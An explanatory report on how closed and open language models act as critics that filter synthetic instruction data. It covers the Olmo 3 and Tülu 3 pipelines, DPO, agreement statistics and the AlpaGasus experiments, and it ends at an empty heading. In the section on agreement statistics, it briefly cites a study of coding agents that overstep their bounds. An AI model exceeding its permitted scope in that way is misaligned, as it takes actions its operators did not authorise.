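# Closed frontier models as filters for synthetic instruction data, and whether open models can replace them as critics

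## How does a model filter training data for another model?

Synthetic instruction data are instructions and matching responses that a language model wrote, in whole or in part, and that developers use to train another language model. This training comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version names George W. Bush and then drifts into text about state governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which starts from the same pretrained model and adds training on instructions and preferences, answers in two sentences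 and stops.

At first, people often wrote the examples for this further training. According to Lambert, large synthetic datasets, which are written by models, now work best for most tasks. But some of the examples models write are wrong or irrelevant, and a model trained on them learns the mistakes too. Developers therefore filter the examples, keeping some and dropping the rest. Another model, the critic (also called a judge or an evaluator), usually decides which to keep. Many groups that build open language models have used a closed commercial model as the critic, and it is unclear how much they would lose by using an open one.

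### From instructions to a trained student

Developers first collect instructions from public datasets and logs of real conversations with chatbots, or have a model generate them. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues did both for the model family in *Tülu 3* (2024). To vary the generated instructions, they gave the model a persona, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a matching problem. They also removed instructions that overlapped with their test questions, because training a model on test questions inflates its score.

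Next, a model called the teacher writes one or more responses to each instruction. The critic scores the responses, the filter keeps or drops them, and the student trains on what remains. (Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.) Finally, the developers test the student on questions with known answers or have another model grade its responses.

A closed model can serve in this pipeline as the teacher, the critic or the grader of the finished student. Replacing the critic with an open model doesn't replace a closed teacher or grader. If the same model filters the data and grades the student, a high grade may partly reflect that the student learned that model's preferences.

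### Scoring one response, or ranking several

In its simplest form the critic reads one instruction with one response and returns a score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ALPAGASUS*, wrote the filter as

$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge \tau\}$$

where $V$ is the full dataset, $x$ is one example from it, $G(x)$ is the critic's score, $\tau$ is the threshold and $S$ is the set that survives. Here is an invented case with scores from 0 to 5.

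| Instruction | Response | Score | Kept at τ = 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert 3 kilometres to metres. | 3,000 metres. | 5 | Yes |
| Name the capital of Australia. | Sydney. | 1 | No |
| Explain in one sentence why ice floats. | A correct explanation in two sentences. | 4 | No |

Lowering the threshold to 4 would let the ice example back in. Changing the critic's prompt might too, because a critic told to score only accuracy should not mark down a correct answer for its length. A filter consists of a model, a prompt and a threshold, so a developer who swaps the model may have to adjust the other two.

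The critic's other use is to rank several responses to the same instruction. Suppose three models are asked to explain in one sentence why ice floats. Response A gives the right reason in one sentence and scores 4.5, response B gives it in two sentences and scores 3.5, and response C wrongly says that ice floats because it is cold and scores 1.5. The developer turns these scores into a preference pair, which is two responses to one instruction with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A is the chosen response. Lambert and colleagues drew the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring responses. Pairing A with B teaches the student to respect the length limit, while pairing A with C teaches it to give the right reason. The threshold filter would have discarded C, but here it is useful as an example of what to avoid.

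Some critics compare two responses and pick the better one without scoring either. Their choice can change when the order of the responses is swapped. *J1* (2025), a paper on training critics, notes that a critic that evaluates one response at a time cannot make this error.

### What the student does with the data

Threshold-filtered data usually goes into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the student to reproduce the given responses. As in pretraining, the student learns to predict each token from those before it, but the loss excludes the instruction's tokens, so the student learns to write responses rather than instructions. If the filter lets "Sydney" through, training makes the student more likely to give that answer. One bad example among many rarely matters much, and Lambert notes that models can recover from some noise at this stage if more training stages follow.

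Preference pairs feed a different method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. SFT shows the student only what to imitate. DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

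$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

with $\Delta_l$ the same difference for $y_l$. The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.
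- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student as it stood after SFT.
- $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure how far the student has moved from the reference on the chosen and the rejected response: positive if the response has become more likely, negative if less.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how firmly training holds the student to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

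The student and the reference start out identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both 0, and the loss on any pair is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. If, after some updates, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 1, then $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ is 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55. Updates are largest for pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order.

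The formula uses only the label on each response, not the critic's scores. A win by 4.5 to 4.4 therefore counts as much as a win by 4.5 to 1.5, and if the critic prefers the worse response, training pushes the student toward it.

Developers often use both methods. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, two model families from the research institute Ai2, go through SFT and then DPO. Their training ends with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

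### Kinds of openness and kinds of critic

People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, and its weights stay private. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as closed, although OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its service. Its open-weight examples are Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1.

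A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. The term "open source" is less settled. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires an AI system's makers to release its weights and complete code, but not all of its training data. They can describe the data instead, if a skilled person could use the description to build a substantially equivalent system. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open" for complete release and gives Ai2's OLMo and Tülu 3 as examples. Tülu 3 is a slightly awkward example because it starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released, and the ratings behind its preference pairs came from GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. Even if a developer publishes every file, nobody outside OpenAI can inspect how GPT-4o produced those ratings.

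Open weights already give a developer most of the practical control over a critic, because the developer can run it on private machines, keep the same version for years and retrain it. The critic's training data matter to someone who wants to know where its judgements come from.

Critics also differ in how developers make them. A prompted critic is a general-purpose model with a grading prompt and no special training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written before the score. A fine-tuned critic is an open-weight model trained further to grade responses. *J1* trains its critic by reinforcement learning. The critic scores two responses to the same instruction and receives a reward of 1 if its scores put them in the known correct order.

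A reward model returns a number and no explanation. *ALMA* (2024) explains that developers build one by adding a small output layer to a language model and training it to produce a score directly, whereas a prompted critic writes its score as text. The training data are usually preference pairs, and the model learns scores $r$ such that the first response beats the second with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Because only the difference between scores matters, Rafailov and colleagues note that adding any amount that depends only on the instruction leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So this training doesn't guarantee that a score of 3 on a chemistry question means the same as a score of 3 on a poem. This does no harm when a reward model ranks responses to one instruction, but a developer who applies a single threshold across a whole dataset has to check that the scores are comparable.

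### How good is the critic?

The obvious measure is agreement, the share of examples on which two critics, or a critic and people, give the same verdict. Some of it comes from luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently, each at its own overall rate of "good" and "bad". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People do not reach 1 either. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, and the average kappa between two experts was 0.801.

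Correlation, another common measure, is less affected than kappa by scores that are consistently too high or too low. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical critic that marks everything 0.3 points too low. Its scores correlate with people's at 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. A constant offset is a minor fault in a filter because the developer can lower the threshold to match, but changing the threshold can't fix a critic that ranks examples in the wrong order.

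In most datasets worth filtering, good examples far outnumber bad ones, so raw agreement is misleading. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two critics on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 are bad. The table adds kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, and a third "critic" that keeps every response. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and recall is the share of bad examples that the critic flags.

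| Critic | Agreement with labels | Kappa | Precision on bad | Recall on bad | Bad examples in the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 85% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 20 of 804 |
| Judge B | 90% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 36 of 884 |
| Keeps everything | 92% | 0 | – | 0 | 83 of 1,000 |

The useless critic has the highest agreement. Kappa reveals that it is useless, but still ranks Judge B above Judge A. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they average the recall on bad examples with the recall on good ones. However, they want to compare how often different models misbehave, and filtering involves a different trade-off. Judge A discards 133 good examples to catch 63 bad ones, while Judge B discards 69 to catch 47. A looks like the better filter when a teacher can write more examples cheaply, but B may be better when good examples are scarce.

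Kappa is hard to interpret when bad examples are very rare. If two critics each flag ten examples in 1,000 with no overlap, they agree on 98 percent of the examples, but their kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their bounds, compares Google's Gemini 3 Flash with human labels and reports a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and just below zero on two rare kinds. It attributes the low values to the statistic. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern among three models labelling answers, but concluded that the models really disagreed about which answers deserved the rare label. Either explanation can be right when there are only a few bad cases, and the remedy is to collect more of them and report precision and recall on them. Pairwise verdicts mostly avoid the problem because neither response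 is the likely winner in advance.

### Two tests of replacement

A developer who wants to replace a closed critic with an open one can compare the two critics' verdicts on the same examples, or test a student model trained on the data the open critic selects. Comparing verdicts takes little compute because it requires no training. But it treats the closed critic's verdicts as correct, so the open critic scores lower wherever the two disagree, even when the open critic is right. Human labels on a sample show which critic erred.

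Testing the student means training one student on each critic's selection and evaluating both students. For a fair comparison, the instructions, teacher, training settings and number of kept examples should stay the same. If a stricter critic keeps fewer examples, the comparison will also measure the effect of a smaller dataset.

Comparing two critics by how often they agree can give a different result from comparing the students trained on the data they keep. If a dataset holds many more good examples than the student needs, two critics can keep quite different subsets and produce equally good students. An open critic can also agree with a closed one on 95 percent of examples but let through most of the wrong mathematics, which will make its student worse at mathematics. The student test comes closer to what developers care about, but it is expensive and noisy. When Lambert and colleagues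 ran SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, its average benchmark score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A developer who trained one student per critic would therefore learn very little about the critics from a one-point gap.

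## Where do open training pipelines still use closed models?

Language models began to write their own training instructions in 2022. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), a pretrained model reads some of 175 hand-written instructions and writes new ones with responses. Simple rules remove poor and repetitive examples, and the same model then trains on the rest. The experiments used GPT-3, a closed model, but it learned only from its own output.

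*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes how Stanford's 2023 model Alpaca kept the Self-Instruct procedure for its instructions and took its responses from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already trained to follow instructions. The student was LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights researchers could download. Many open developers copied this arrangement. When GPT-4 was released, they used it as the teacher, and later as the critic too. GPT-4o was the critic for Tülu 3 in 2024.

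Some researchers avoided closed teachers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started from human-written web pages and had a model generate an instruction that each page would answer. They used the same model to select the best instruction-page pairs, then trained a new version on them. On the Alpaca leaderboard, the model produced after two rounds beat every other LLaMA-based model that did not rely on distillation. But GPT-4 judged that leaderboard, so the evaluation still relied on a closed model.

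### What closed models wrote for Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good case for an audit because Ai2 published its data and named most of the models that produced it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main variants, each available in 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes: Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post about the release, describes both training recipes as distilled from open and closed models.

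Olmo 3 uses data from closed models even before fine-tuning, in midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens that follows pretraining and strengthens mathematics, programming and question answering. GPT-4o-mini, a small closed OpenAI model, rewrote Reddit posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two other closed OpenAI models, wrote out reasoning for mathematics, programming and puzzle-like problems. GPT-4.1 also edited an existing set of mathematical solutions for clarity. These sets total about 7.7 billion tokens by Ettinger and colleagues' counts, just under 8 percent of the mix.

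That 8 percent seems to matter. In a small test run, adding one of the reasoning sets raised scores by about 14 points on a mathematics benchmark and by 14 and 20 points on two programming benchmarks, compared with a run that already had plenty of mathematics and code. Every variant of Olmo 3 starts from the midtrained model, so even RL-Zero, which skips fine-tuning and goes straight to reinforcement learning, was trained on text from GPT-4.1.

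Fine-tuning adds more closed-model output. Olmo 3 Instruct inherited many examples from older Ai2 datasets, some with responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ettinger and colleagues replaced those responses with new ones from GPT-4.1, which improved the data but still relied on an OpenAI model.

About 228,000 of the 2.15 million SFT instructions teach Instruct to use tools such as a search engine. Most of these examples are simulated. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 received descriptions of software functions and wrote the whole conversation, including the user's requests, the assistant's function calls and their results. A program then discarded conversations that called any other functions. A smaller number of examples record real tool use by two agents, one running on GPT-4.1-mini that searched scientific papers and one running on GPT-5 that searched the web.

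### What closed models filtered

GPT-5 also rated candidate web-search questions from 1 to 5 on whether they called for a long answer, whether the facts were verifiable and how much searching they required. Ettinger and colleagues kept only questions that scored 4 or 5. This is the threshold filter from the previous section, but applied to instructions before responses exist.

For some of Instruct's preference pairs, four models answered each instruction and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues always took two of the four answers from weak models, because the newer judge had brought no gain until they widened the gap between good and bad responses. The answers came from a pool of about twenty models, all open-weight except GPT-4.1, which therefore sometimes scored its own answers.

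Much of Think's programming data also depends on a closed model for filtering. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and a program kept those that passed a set of tests written by GPT-4.1. If a test is wrong, the filter rejects good solutions or admits bad ones, as a mistaken critic would. This dataset supplies 467,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples for the smaller Think model, about a fifth.

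GPT-4.1 did similar work for reinforcement learning. It rewrote programming problems, solved them and wrote tests. Ettinger and colleagues kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80 percent of the tests. This rule catches disagreements between the solution and the tests, but not a misunderstanding that GPT-4.1 repeated in both.

### What open models did instead

Open-weight models did a large share of the work, including jobs that earlier Ai2 pipelines had given to GPT-4o.

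- QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the reasoning and answers in Think's fine-tuning data. Ai2 had little choice here, since a student can imitate reasoning only if it sees it, and OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning of its models hidden.
- Qwen3, another Alibaba family, supplied all of Think's preference pairs and many of Instruct's. The 32-billion-parameter version wrote the chosen response and the 0.6-billion-parameter version the rejected one, with no critic to compare them.
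- Qwen3 32B was also the critic during reinforcement learning, where it scored answers to general chat questions.
- Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 wrote several of the midtraining sets. In two cases Qwen3 recreated data that other groups had made with Meta's Llama, whose licence Ai2 wanted to avoid.
- OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, Ai2's own earlier model, wrote the tasks that teach Olmo 3 to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues had tried several closed and open models before they settled on it.
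- Google's Gemma 3 screened scientific PDFs for personal information, and the resulting rules removed 4.9 percent of the documents.

No single rule easily explains which jobs went to closed models and which went to open ones. Price doesn't explain it, because GPT-4o-mini, a paid model, generated a pool of 21.6 billion tokens of Reddit questions, far more than the final mix used. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, since an open critic scored chat answers in the last stage of training, while GPT-4.1 scored them in the stage before. The evidence doesn't show that each closed model was necessary, because Ettinger and colleagues report no comparison with an open substitute for most of these jobs.

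### Other recent pipelines

Developers elsewhere have gone further in replacing closed models. A dash in the table means that no model is listed for that role, though the developers may still have used one.

| Pipeline | Generator | Critic or filter | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Qwen3 and others | GPT-4.1 for some preference pairs, GPT-5 for search questions, Qwen3 32B in reinforcement learning | GPT-4.1 on AlpacaEval; mostly automatic answer checks elsewhere |
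| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 | Programs, some running tests by GPT-4.1; Qwen3 32B in reinforcement learning | As for Instruct |
| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | QwQ-32B | No preference stage | Automatic answer checks and code tests |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Qwen3 32B for reasoning data | GPT-4o, through Tülu 3's preference data | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super, human-feedback stage (2026) | The student itself | An open-weight critic from NVIDIA | – |
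| Nemotron 3 Ultra, distillation stage (2026) | The student itself | Specialised teacher models | – |

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built the OpenThoughts3 dataset, described in *OpenThoughts*, to train reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues, who reused much of the dataset, report that QwQ-32B wrote its answers and that Guha, Marten and colleagues trained their own student model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. They needed no critic to rank responses because they used no preference pairs. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, adds preference training.

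A large company can supply its own critic, as NVIDIA does for its Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists among its released files the critic used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage in which the student learns to write more like those of its responses that score well. The critic, Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603, appears from its name to be based on Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. "GenRM" stands for generative reward model, one that writes its assessment as text. Anyone with enough hardware can download this critic and run it on other data.

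*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the teacher also acts as a kind of critic. The student writes a response, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and the student is trained to move its own probabilities toward the teacher's. NVIDIA trained several specialised teachers for this. Developers can easily get a teacher's probabilities for the student's text from a model they run themselves, but usually cannot get them from a closed service. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used distillation even earlier in training, with both models trained on 1 trillion tokens using the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as the teacher.

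### Indirect dependence

A developer who filters an open-weight teacher's responses with an open-weight critic can truthfully say that the project called no closed model. It is harder to tell whether a closed model contributed indirectly, because that requires tracing the data used to train the teacher and the critic, the models that generated those data, the data used to train those models, and so on.

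Hugging Face made SmolLM3's preference pairs for reasoning from two sizes of Qwen3, but for ordinary chat it reused Tülu 3's preference data. GPT-4o's ratings had already determined which responses in that data counted as better, so they influenced SmolLM3 without Hugging Face having to call GPT-4o.

Olmo 3 inherits closed-model output from several earlier datasets. Its midtraining mix includes 246 million tokens of reasoning generated by Google's closed Gemini, from a dataset that other researchers had published. It also includes 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Ettinger and colleagues mention only light changes to that data, so the base model was probably trained on some of the older closed-model responses that they replaced for Instruct.

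Closed models also have a weaker influence on pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort web pages by quality, using examples of good and ordinary text. The good examples included OpenHermes-2.5, which consists mostly of GPT-4's output, and UltraChat and WildChat, whose responses come from ChatGPT. The classifier's scores helped determine which pages to drop and which to repeat in a web collection that supplies three quarters of the pretraining data. Closed models' writing was therefore part of the standard for a good page, although no closed model read the pages themselves.

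Inherited text can also name the model that wrote it, and a student trained on that text may introduce itself as ChatGPT. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that mention other developers' models, and they remark that getting a model to identify itself correctly takes real work when so much of its data is distilled. This cleaning is sensible, but it also removes the easiest clue to where a response came from. Ai2 lists its sources separately, but when a dataset has no such list, later users may be unable to tell which model wrote a response.

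The training data of most open-weight teachers can't be traced far. Alibaba has not published Qwen3's, so outsiders can't establish how much closed-model text the model learned from. Olmo 3's preference pairs, SmolLM3 and NVIDIA's critic inherit that uncertainty. Even a developer who avoided synthetic data would probably still train on some closed-model text. Olmo 3's main web crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, and people had posted plenty of its output by then. A developer can document that it called no closed model, but it is almost impossible to prove that no closed model contributed to a model trained on the recent web.

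### AlpacaEval and the closed evaluator

A developer who has replaced the closed teacher and critic with open models still has to show that the student performs well. A program can check answers to mathematics and programming benchmarks but not the quality of open-ended chat, so open pipelines still use closed models to judge it.

AlpacaEval, the successor to the leaderboard on which Li and colleagues competed, tests a model on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge model picks the better of the model's response and a reference response. The score is the share of wins, statistically corrected because judges tend to favour longer answers. In the standard version, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference responses and acts as the judge. Ettinger and colleagues switched the judge to GPT-4.1 to make the results more reliable and cut the cost by about 90 percent.

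For Olmo 3 Instruct, GPT-4.1 wrote training responses, ranked preference pairs and graded the result. Ettinger and colleagues ran a comparison that bears on whether this overlap inflated the grade. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, which initially scored 23.8 on AlpacaEval, on different preference data. Its score rose to 47.0 with pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 and to 46.1 with pairs from the two sizes of Qwen3, which involved no judge. Scores on this benchmark vary by about 1.2 points between repeated runs, so the 0.9-point gap is no sign that training on the judge's own rankings inflated the score. The test is narrow, though, because the starting model may already have learned from GPT-4.1's responses in SFT.

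The evaluator also influences which model Ai2 releases. Ettinger and colleagues ranked candidate versions of Instruct by average score, then looked at response length and tried the models by hand. GPT-4.1 has only a small influence, because AlpacaEval, which it judges, is one of about twenty scores in their results. A lower AlpacaEval score also does not rule out a release. Ai2 released a new version of the 32-billion-parameter Think model after longer reinforcement learning lowered its AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1 and raised its score on a test of following precise instructions from 47.6 to 68.1.

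Ettinger and colleagues keep this benchmark even though they dislike the showy style that scores well on it. They say there are few better tests of chat, and that a smaller lab needs the attention a familiar benchmark score attracts. To compare Olmo 3 with its rivals, Ai2 also had GPT-4.1 grade models whose developers had no part in that choice. These included OpenThinker3, the student model trained on OpenThoughts3, and Apertus, a fully open model from a publicly funded Swiss consortium.

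Closed models are also used elsewhere in the tests. GPT-4o is the default judge for parts of HELMET, a benchmark of long-document tasks that Ettinger and colleagues used, and it wrote the incorrect answer options for several of their multiple-choice tests. For the narrower question of whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer, most of the safety benchmarks already use WildGuard, an open-weight classifier from Ai2.

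Replacing the judge on AlpacaEval would make new scores incomparable with old ones, a real obstacle for a benchmark valued mainly for comparison. But Ai2 accepted this when it moved from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and it reran the rival models under its own settings. It could have switched to an open judge with the same effort, provided that the judge's verdicts were good enough. Another option is to use human preferences, and *Apertus* (2025) lists collecting them from Swiss and multilingual users as future work, to guide both the training and the evaluation of later models.

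## Does filtering with a closed model produce a better student?

### The AlpaGasus experiment

AlpaGasus (2023), the source of the filter formula above, is the usual starting point for this question. Researchers still use its method as a baseline. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), for example, reruns it with GPT-4o-mini as the critic. In the original experiment, Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to rate the 52,002 examples behind Stanford's Alpaca. They gave it each instruction, any accompanying input and the response, and asked it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5, with the score on the first line and an explanation on the next. The explanation could not affect the score because a language model generates text in order.

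After looking at the distribution of scores, Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 4.5, which kept 9,229 examples, less than 18 percent of the data. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, using the original Alpaca training script. GPT-4 then compared these students' responses with those of students trained on all the data, using 730 instructions from four test sets. It judged each pair of responses in both orders, and a student counted as the winner if it won at least once and never lost. The students trained on filtered data won more often than they lost on all four sets at both sizes.

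A smaller dataset might help for reasons unrelated to the critic, so Chen and colleagues also trained a pair of students on about 9,000 randomly drawn examples. The students trained on filtered data beat these too. This is the paper's best evidence that ChatGPT's scores were useful, because the students being compared differed only in which examples they saw.

The threshold mattered a good deal. Lowering it to 4.0 added about 30,000 examples, bringing the total to 39,000. The student trained on these beat the full-data student on two test sets, showed no advantage on the other two, and did worse than AlpaGasus. Removing good examples also made the student worse. Chen and colleagues trained on random subsets of the 9,229 and found that it took about 6,000 examples to match the full-data student, and that using all 9,229 worked best.

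GPT-4 is a biased evaluator, so Chen and colleagues also asked three people to compare the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus with a student of the same size trained on the full data. By majority vote on 160 instructions, AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. If the students were equally good, the 96 decided cases would split this unevenly only about three times in 1,000. The human evaluation didn't include the student trained on the random sample, so it is more direct evidence for using a smaller dataset than for using the critic to select it.

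Changing the critic or its prompt gave similar results.

- Claude 2, a closed model from Anthropic, gave only whole-number scores and kept about 8,000 examples. The resulting student beat the full-data student on three of the four test sets and clearly beat a random sample of the same size.
- When the prompt asked ChatGPT about helpfulness instead of accuracy, only about 2,000 examples survived. The student again beat the full-data student on three sets, and it beat the random sample on all four.
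- ChatGPT also filtered responses that GPT-4, a stronger model, had written. A quarter of that dataset gave results comparable to the whole and much better than a random quarter.

The last result suggests that a critic does not have to be as capable as the teacher it checks.

### Smaller gains on tests with fixed answers

The benefit is smaller on benchmarks that need no judge. The table gives scores on BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), DROP (reading comprehension), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects).

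| Student and training data | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random 9k | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 7B, filtered 9k | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
| 7B, all 52k | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | 40.86 |
| 13B, random 9k | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |
| 13B, filtered 9k | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B, all 52k | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |

Compared with training on the full data, training on the filtered data raised scores by less than one point on each of the first three benchmarks and lowered MMLU by about two. Gains that small could easily disappear with another random seed. The comparison with the random sample is more encouraging, because the filtered data led to higher scores all eight times. Cutting the dataset at random lowered the smaller student's MMLU score by 3.9 points, while choosing the examples with ChatGPT lowered it by 2.0. So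 ChatGPT seems to have chosen better than chance, but not well enough to make up for the 43,000 examples it removed.

The lower MMLU score may be specific to Alpaca. Chen and colleagues also filtered Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, and kept 2,996. At 13 billion parameters, the student trained on the filtered set beat the full-data student on all four benchmarks, including MMLU (46.92 against 46.13). At 7 billion, it scored slightly lower on MMLU and higher on the other three, though on one of them by only 0.12 points.

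### What the critic discarded

Chen and colleagues broke down the results on one test set by skill. The smaller AlpaGasus student was at least as good as the full-data student on 22 of 29 skills, but had no advantage on the other seven, which included writing code. They then searched the training data for the names of four programming languages. The filter had kept 85 of the 718 matching examples, removing 88 percent of them, compared with 82 percent of the data overall.

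*AlpaGasus* attributes its model's weak coding to the filter, which removed a larger share of coding examples than of other kinds. That is plausible, but on HumanEval, which also tests coding, the model trained on filtered data did no worse than the one trained on the full set. It is also unclear whether Alpaca's coding examples were unusually bad or ChatGPT scored them unusually harshly. *LASER* (2025), a paper on data selection, lends general support to the second explanation, reporting that quality scorers often ignore what a particular kind of task needs, such as a correct solution in mathematics or programming. Developers can limit the problem by filtering each category separately, so that none shrinks much more than the rest.

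ChatGPT plainly misjudged some responses. One instruction asked for a banana to be classified as animal or vegetable, and the response was "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave it 2.0, explaining that a banana counts as a vegetable and that the response had called it an animal, although the response had also concluded that it was a vegetable. The wording is clumsy and perhaps not worth imitating, but ChatGPT's stated reason is a misreading. A blank response to a request for a company logo also scored 2.0, and "No output required", in answer to a request for a poster, scored 2.5.

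The scores also measured more than accuracy. A sound comparison of commercial and investment banks got 4.0, below the threshold, because ChatGPT marked it down for too few examples and too little detail. A list of non-alcoholic drinks that included milkshakes twice got 4.5 and was kept. Scores moved in half-point steps, and about 30,000 examples were exactly one step below the threshold, so small preferences like these determined much of the student's training data.

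### Keeping the longest responses instead

Selecting the examples with the longest responses is much cheaper than filtering with ChatGPT and can work better. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, and separately on the 1,000 that ChatGPT had scored highest. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both preferred the student trained on long responses. The result held when each method selected 9,000 examples, the size of the original AlpaGasus set.

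The two methods chose almost entirely different examples. ChatGPT had given most of the 1,000 longest responses a score of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have thrown them away.

Students trained on long responses write long responses, which model judges tend to rate higher. Zhao and colleagues tested whether that explained the result. They first prevented the AlpaGasus student from ending its answer before 150 tokens. It still lost to the student trained on the longest responses, though forcing a model past its natural stopping point may well make its answers worse. A fairer check used prompts to bring two students based on Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, to similar average lengths: 143 tokens for AlpaGasus and 158 for the student trained on the longest responses, which won again. People told to ignore length also preferred the student trained on the longest responses in 71 percent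 of 425 votes, but they compared it with the student trained on all of Alpaca, not with AlpaGasus.

Selecting the longest responses did not beat AlpaGasus on every test. With Mistral-7B as the student, AlpaGasus scored 6.06 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and the longest responses scored 5.80. On AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama-2-13B, AlpaGasus won 4.87 percent of comparisons and the longest responses won 4.80 percent. AlpaGasus had a slightly larger lead (4.32 against 4.09 percent) when both methods selected from Evol-Instruct, a dataset of more complex instructions answered by ChatGPT.

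On Alpaca, a student trained on the 1,000 longest responses beat one trained on 1,000 random examples in 72 percent of comparisons and lost in 10 percent. On Evol-Instruct, it won 40 percent and lost 31 percent. Selecting for length therefore seems to owe much of its success to Alpaca's many very short answers. Still, on Alpaca, the dataset AlpaGasus is best known for filtering, length worked about as well as ChatGPT's 52,000 ratings, and usually better. Other signals also take little compute, such as the one in Superfiltering, which scores examples with the small open model GPT-2.

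### Training settings can reverse the result

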